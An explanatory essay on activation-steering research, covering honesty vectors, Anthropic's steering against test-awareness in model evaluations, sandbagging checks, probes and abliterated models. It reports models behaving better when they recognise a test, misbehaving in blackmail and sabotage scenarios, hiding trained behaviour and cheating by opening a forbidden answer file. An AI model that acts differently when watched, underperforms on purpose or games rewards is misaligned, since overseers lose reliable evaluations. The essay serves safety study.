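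The original honesty tool didn't help on some of the models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives results for two groups of Llama 3.3 70B models that Sheshadri's team had trained to resist confessing. The investigator discovered the hidden behaviour 42–44% of the time without steering and 35–39% of the time with the original tool. A new honesty vector, applied differently, raised the rate to 83–91%.

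This is a large gain, but the new tool's developers ran the comparison themselves, and they changed the contrast examples and the steering method together. They credit both changes, but the reported rates don't show how much each contributed. The results also suggest that one failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a better vector would also fail.

### Steering in tests before release

The clearest evidence that a major developer uses steering comes from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its safety tests when it releases a model. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, so Anthropic uses steering to weaken the model's representation of being tested and checks whether the model then behaves worse.

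Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such an experiment on 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence from an audit. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% of cases its replies mentioned that the scenario might be a test.

Anthropic chose 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as having a conversation with a user. Anthropic took the difference between the two prompts' activations at their final tokens, then steered against the resulting vector at every token of the scenario.

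Steering against any of the 14 vectors made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Steering against some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, but for most of the 14 the rate was zero or between 1% and 5%. Steering with ten random sparse-autoencoder features had a smaller effect on how often it mentioned tests and caused no misbehaviour.

Reporting the highest of 14 results makes the effect look somewhat larger, but the comparison with random features makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. The random features are a weaker check on the four vectors from prompt pairs, because Anthropic matched their length only to that of the other sparse-autoencoder features. In *SteerCheck*, Luo and colleagues also found that vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts.

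Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might combine awareness of tests with something about ethics, or that the steering might have weakened the model's reasoning. The effect also depended on the scenario. Misbehaviour rose to only a few percent in a test of research sabotage and stayed at zero in one about financial crime. In an earlier version of the model, the features' activation without steering only weakly predicted misbehaviour.

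Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on its awareness of being tested. But even with steering, the final version misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without steering (about 11%).

In 2026, Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 using only vectors from contrasting prompts, including one averaged over many pairs. It improved the control vectors by making them from similar pairs with irrelevant content, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. It set the steering strength at a tenth of the model's average activation length in the middle layer, about the most it could use before a noticeable number of replies became garbled.

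Only the vector for testing versus conversation clearly increased misbehaviour, mainly in tests where an AI auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour over a conversation. The model became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotage, deception and sycophancy, misbehaviour stayed near zero.

Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in the tests. Or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the second explanation shouldn't be very hard to test.

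The steering also didn't remove all awareness of the test. Anthropic used a second model to interpret Opus 4.6's activations during the blackmail test and found that the activations still often indicated awareness, even when the reply no longer mentioned it. The experiment therefore shows how Opus 4.6 behaves when it is less aware of being tested, but not how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

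One experiment on Opus 4.6 is closer to the refusal paper. To check whether the model was deliberately scoring badly on laboratory biology questions, Anthropic steered it against both refusal vectors and test-awareness vectors. If the model had been holding back knowledge it considered dangerous, its scores might have risen. They didn't change significantly, so the test provided no evidence that it was holding back.

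Anthropic used emotion vectors in safety tests of the later Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of that model's system card, Anthropic derived the vectors from stories about characters who feel particular emotions. Surprisingly, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering towards negative ones reduced them.

It is hard to tell how much of this testing comes from the MATS papers. Anthropic doesn't cite them in its account of the Sonnet 4.5 experiments. Subtracting the activations of two short prompts is almost exactly ActAdd's method, and the averaged vector for Opus 4.6 resembles CAA. But the sparse-autoencoder features come from a separate line of interpretability research, and other groups had been subtracting activations since 2023.

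The ActAdd and CAA papers both have authors who have worked at Anthropic, so the papers probably had some influence there. Anthropic's researchers almost certainly knew the methods, though they might well have developed similar tests without them.

### Products

In both system cards, Anthropic uses steering in testing and doesn't present it as a feature of the released model. There is no clear public example of a major developer building a steering vector into its regular chatbot, although a company could do so without announcing it. Google came fairly close with Gemini, but its internal team came to prefer a system prompt.

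Developers seem to have used methods that read activations more than methods that change them. Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (November 2026) that Anthropic already uses probes, which read activations, to flag possible problems before an answer reaches the user. The article also describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses probes during training. In one example, models learned to look up the answers to maths puzzles in a file they had been told not to open, and Goodfire used a probe to penalise this cheating. So far, the company has tried the method only on models about 1/300 the size of the largest ones.

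Neither use adds a vector to a deployed model's activations. A probe also has a practical advantage as a safeguard, because a false alarm needn't change the model's answer, whereas a steering vector changes the model's computation whenever the developer applies it.

Refusal removal is the method that has clearly reached users, through the thousands of abliterated models that people share online. Its adopters are mostly people who want fewer safeguards.

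### Did the refusal paper inspire all the frontier labs?

Nanda also wrote that the refusal paper inspired at least some research within every frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). Published work supports this more strongly for some companies than for others.

Meta is the clearest case of a developer using the methods. Most of the team behind the ReFAT defence worked there, and they built directly on the refusal-direction paper. At Anthropic, the refusal vectors in the Opus 4.6 tests and Arditi's part in persona vectors both suggest a connection, but the company was already working on similar ideas. A footnote in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* mentions an Anthropic update on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when they see a trigger. Anthropic had found signs that this behaviour, like refusal, depends on a single dimension.

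Google DeepMind's published steering experiments on Gemini grew out of CAA, so they don't support a claim about the refusal paper. There is no equally clear published example from OpenAI. Nanda's claim is plausible because he works at Google DeepMind and may know about unpublished projects, and because it requires only "at least some research". Public evidence confirms it only in part.

The method is now familiar enough that an AI system has applied it. Researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to make a small Qwen model better at maths. Astra found that the small model often got stuck repeating itself, so it wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition and used them to compute a direction for editing the weights. The researchers presented this as a new kind of programming. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed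 that the edit is equivalent to activation steering with a strength that depends on the current activations.

### What the refusal result shows about interpretability

When the refusal post came out in 2024, Arditi's team argued that the edit's success validated their interpretability results. Nanda wrote in the comments that the project was primarily interpretability research, not safety research. The team wanted to see whether knowledge of a model's internals could be useful on a real task. He thought they had tentatively succeeded, though less than he would have liked.

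Some readers doubted that refusal was an important safety problem. One argued that a model that does what its user asks isn't misaligned, and that refusals mainly enforce company policy. Nanda agreed that refusals have little to do with the risk of a deceptive model, but thought they would matter for preventing misuse once models could help terrorists build better bioweapons.

Another reader objected that the result did little to validate the team's methods because it wasn't useful in practice. The reader argued that interpretability researchers can easily convince themselves they understand something. Beating a well-tuned alternative would be good evidence that they do, since a mistaken theory is unlikely to produce a better tool, but Arditi's team hadn't shown that their method could do this. The reader also doubted that someone who only wanted to remove refusals would choose ablation over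 fine-tuning.

Defenders replied that the team hadn't been free to choose an easy target. Someone who searches a model for anything interpretable may find a feature for Arabic text, but perhaps only because such features are easy to find. Refusal was one of a fairly small number of behaviours people already cared about, so success there is better evidence that the methods work beyond convenient examples. The critic accepted that this made the result slightly better.

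Nanda also argued that a new technique slightly worse than fine-tuning would still be a partial victory, and better than most earlier interpretability work had managed. He suggested that it could be the better choice when memory or computing power is limited, because it requires no training. He asked whether a good result on HarmBench would count as success. The reply was that beating the best existing methods under the same conditions would count.

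The published paper did include HarmBench results, but they were mixed because Llama 2's default system prompt blocked most of the edit's effect. The reader doubted that anyone would choose ablation, but abliteration later became popular.

This popularity is better evidence that the methods are useful than that the theory behind them is correct. People choose a tool because it takes few resources and works well enough, which can be true even if the theory is incomplete. Wollschläger's team later found several refusal directions in models where the original edit also works, so the edit's success couldn't have shown that there was only one.

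Hewitt adds a more general reason for caution. He trained one steering vector that makes a model do one of four tasks, depending on the coefficient, and two vectors that each produce one task but whose sum produces an unrelated third. If directions simply stood for concepts, a larger coefficient should produce more of the same concept, and adding two vectors should combine their effects.

Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that a difference-in-means vector would do the same. They do show that a model can respond to the same direction in completely different ways, and that a vector's effect at one strength is a poor guide to its effect at another. Hewitt accepts that steering often works well. Much like the critic in 2024, he recommends judging each method by strong tests of what it does, not by how well it fits the linear picture.
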